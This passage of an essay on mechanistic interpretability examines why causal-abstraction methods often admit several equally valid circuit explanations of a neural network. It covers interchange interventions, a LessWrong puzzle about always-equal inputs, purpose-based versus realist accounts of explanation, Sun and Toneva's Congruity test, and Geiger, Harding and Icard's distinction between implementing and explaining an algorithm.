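Some of these alternatives differ only in their labels, such as OR and NAND (which is False only if both of its inputs are True). But the choice between $h_1$ and $h_2$ matters for deciding where to intervene.

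*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses the same network. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but leaves two candidates, one with only $h_1$ and one with only $h_2$. These are symmetric, so no preference that treats the two units alike can choose between them. Adding interventions rules out these two circuits and leaves only the one with both units. On input 0, setting $h_1$ to 1 changes the output to 1. The circuit with only $h_2$ predicts no change, so it fails, and the circuit with only $h_1$ fails likewise under the same intervention on $h_2$.

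The paper credits interchange interventions for this result, but the result also depends on a rule about omitted units. Each circuit has to predict the effect of setting any unit, and it predicts no effect for units outside the circuit. The 2026 versions of constructive abstraction require no prediction about unaligned units. Under those versions, all three algorithms in the table pass every interchange intervention that applies to them.

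A large model has too many candidates to list. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) therefore tests every subset of one group of neurons, using pretrained language models from three families and questions in ordinary language. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one of the paper's studies, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of alternatives found also depends on the replacement values.

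Finding several circuits does not always mean that the network has several mechanisms, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argue about their circuits for rare and common words. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its alternative circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not. In other cases, the network may do the same thing more than once. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on models that reason step by step in text, where parallel pathways produce the same answer using information from different parts of the text. Each pathway produces the answer, so it would be a mistake to ask which one does.

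### Two inputs that are always equal

The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that an abstraction can pass the formal test and still identify the wrong cause. Its low-level model has inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_3$ copies $X_1$, the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, and $X_4$ does not affect the output. The high-level model is a chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$ in which each variable copies the one before.

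1. The only inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.
2. In the low-level model, $X_1$ causes the output and $X_2$ is irrelevant.
3. The state map takes $Y_1$ from $X_2$, $Y_2$ from $X_3$ and $Y_3$ from $X_5$.
4. The chain is a valid abstraction if every intervention on an intermediate variable has a low-level counterpart that leads to the same high-level state on both inputs. The only intermediate variable is $Y_2$, and its counterpart is $X_3$.
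5. Every case matches. On input $(0,0)$, for instance, setting $X_3$ to 1 gives the high-level state $(0,1,1)$, and so does setting $Y_2$ to 1 in the chain.
6. The chain is therefore a valid abstraction, although it has $X_2$ in the place of the cause.

The mistake appears on input $(1,0)$, where the low-level model's state maps to $(0,1,1)$ but the chain predicts $(0,0,0)$. The post concludes that causal abstraction can get a model's outputs right while misdescribing how the model produces them, and claims that a definition in Geiger and colleagues' journal paper has the same problem.

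One commenter replied that every abstraction depends on the set of inputs. If we number the tested inputs from 1 to $n$ and give the model this number as an extra input, we can build a second model that ignores the number up to $n$ but adds 1 to all its values when the number is $n+1$. An algorithm that fits the original model also fits the second one on all $n$ tested inputs, but generally not on input $n+1$. The post's author agreed and did not find this surprising. The author's complaint was about the quality of the explanation on the original two inputs, so the author also thought that attaching the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the chain was not enough.

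I think the last step of the argument is the weak one. On the two allowed inputs, taking $Y_1$ from $X_1$ gives the same function as taking it from $X_2$. The formal claim is only that the value $X_1$ and $X_2$ share determines the output, which is true. Concluding that $X_2$ causes the output and $X_1$ does not requires a distinction that these inputs cannot support. The post is still right that the label on $Y_1$ makes that conclusion easy to draw.

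The ambiguity disappears once one variable can change without the other. In the example network, $L_S$ and $R$ are also equal on every input, but we can patch them separately, and raising $L_S$ raises the output while raising $R$ lowers it. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were hidden units that copied a common source, strong τ-abstraction would require the chain to predict the effect of setting $X_2$ alone, and the chain would fail. When they are inputs, a researcher can often run the network on $(1,0)$. The ambiguity is more serious when two properties of a text always occur together and nobody can write a text that has only one of them.

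### Choosing among explanations

One response is to accept that a network has many correct descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and an error measure $D$. The best explanation $e$ in the class has the smallest expected error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

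where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to the question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is $1 - L_\mu$ when the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The task is identifiable if only one explanation minimises the error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless, such as a rotation. If several explanations tie, the researcher should report all of them.

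On this view, our purposes determine the task, and once the task is fixed, the network determines the best explanation. But a researcher can choose the task to favour a particular algorithm. The paper concedes that its framework does not prevent this and asks only that researchers report their choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the realist position that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If so, an explanation could suit our purposes and still not be the one in the network. The paper defending the purpose-based view replies that realists also need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

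Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. If "simplest" means the fewest variables, this always selects the input–output model. Restricting the choice to circuits can still leave ties, as in the OR network. Preferring the finest explanation selects the network itself.

There may be no finest algorithm, even among readable ones. The AND network from the section on coordinates fits both an algorithm that copies its inputs and one that checks whether they are equal. Each uses both dimensions of the hidden state, so no third algorithm can give $x_1$, $x_2$ and the equality check separate coordinates. When a finest algorithm exists, it is a good choice, as in the table of eight, where the last row implies all the others.

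Adding inputs and interventions is more effective. If some explanation in the class is exactly right, each addition can only remove rivals from the list of exact fits. The input $(1,0)$ is enough to reject the chain in the puzzle. But in a large network, whether a redundant pathway is active can depend on the context, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The commenter's construction shows that no finite list of inputs rules out every rival. And all eight algorithms for the example network still fit after any number of patches to their own variables. We could reject the shorter ones only by requiring correct predictions about the units they omit, and very few short algorithms for a trained network could meet that requirement.

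### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network runs. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same *implementations*, which are the low-level models that an interpretation correctly describes. The distance between two interpretations is the largest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other. This approach doesn't require choosing one algorithm per network or writing the algorithm down.

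Nobody can list all the implementations, so their test, *Congruity*, uses samples:

1. For each network, make variants by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Check whether one network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map converts each into the other with little error.
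3. Do the same starting from the other network, and repeat both comparisons with new variants.

The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$, where $s$ is the number of comparisons that a network's own variant wins in $n$ rounds of two comparisons each. When the variants always win, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. When they win half the time, the score is 1 and we cannot use activations to tell the networks apart.

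Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the names task, earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

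The scores are hard to compare across tasks. GPT-2 predicting ordinary text scored 0.48 against GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, which is higher than the average score among the sorting algorithms. A more basic problem is that making the variants requires a known circuit, and circuits are often not unique. A high score also doesn't show what the shared algorithm is.

The theory behind the test has a related limit. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but only up to a margin that includes each interpretation's *compression*, the largest distance between two of its implementations. For an input–output model with unrestricted alignment maps, this distance is at its maximum, so the result guarantees nothing. They connect this case to Sutter and colleagues' theorem that any algorithm fits when the maps are unrestricted.

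### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, distinguishes between a system implementing an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the system's behaviour. A network can implement several algorithms at once under the permissive notion of implementation described earlier.

They illustrate the difference with a logic circuit for hierarchical equality. Psychologists would propose the algorithm from the section on constructive abstraction, which stores the two comparisons, here $B_1 = [a_1 = a_2]$ and $B_2 = [a_3 = a_4]$, and then compares them. The circuit also has two intermediate variables, but different ones:

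$$D_1 = [a_1 = a_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[a_1 = a_2] = [a_3 = a_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2.$$

$D_2$ is the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs, and nothing uses $D_1$. The change of variables $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$ loses no information and turns the circuit into exactly the psychologists' algorithm. Setting $B_1$ to 0 then means fixing $D_1$ at 0 and rewriting the equation for $D_2$ so that it computes whether $a_3$ and $a_4$ differ.

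Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as an implementation, because the translation lets us set either comparison without changing the other. But we might not want to explain the circuit's success by saying it compares the two pairs separately. They attribute this reluctance to what we expect from a good explanation, given that we see only a sample of a system's behaviour, may want to know how it will respond to further training, and rarely have an exact definition of the task.

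Suppose a child solves the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the psychologists' algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also solve it with shapes and arrows, because the arrows only need to feed into the variable for "same". If they fail, that variable represented sameness only within a narrower domain. Similar predictions are possible for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira.

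Explanations often also claim that part of a network *represents* a property. To represent a property, the part must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and therefore gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the answer is not an error. We can say that the network misrepresented the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, which fits slightly less well. So even if only one algorithm were an exact abstraction, it might not be the best explanation.

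The account relies most on the requirement that a map reflect the way the system works, but it gives no formal test for this. According to the account, the right restrictions on maps will probably differ between kinds of system and task. Prediction on new inputs can't separate all the candidates either. In the example network, the models $O = L_S + c$ and $O = L_T$ agree on every input, including untried ones, and each takes its variable from a single neuron. They differ only in which neuron's patches they predict.
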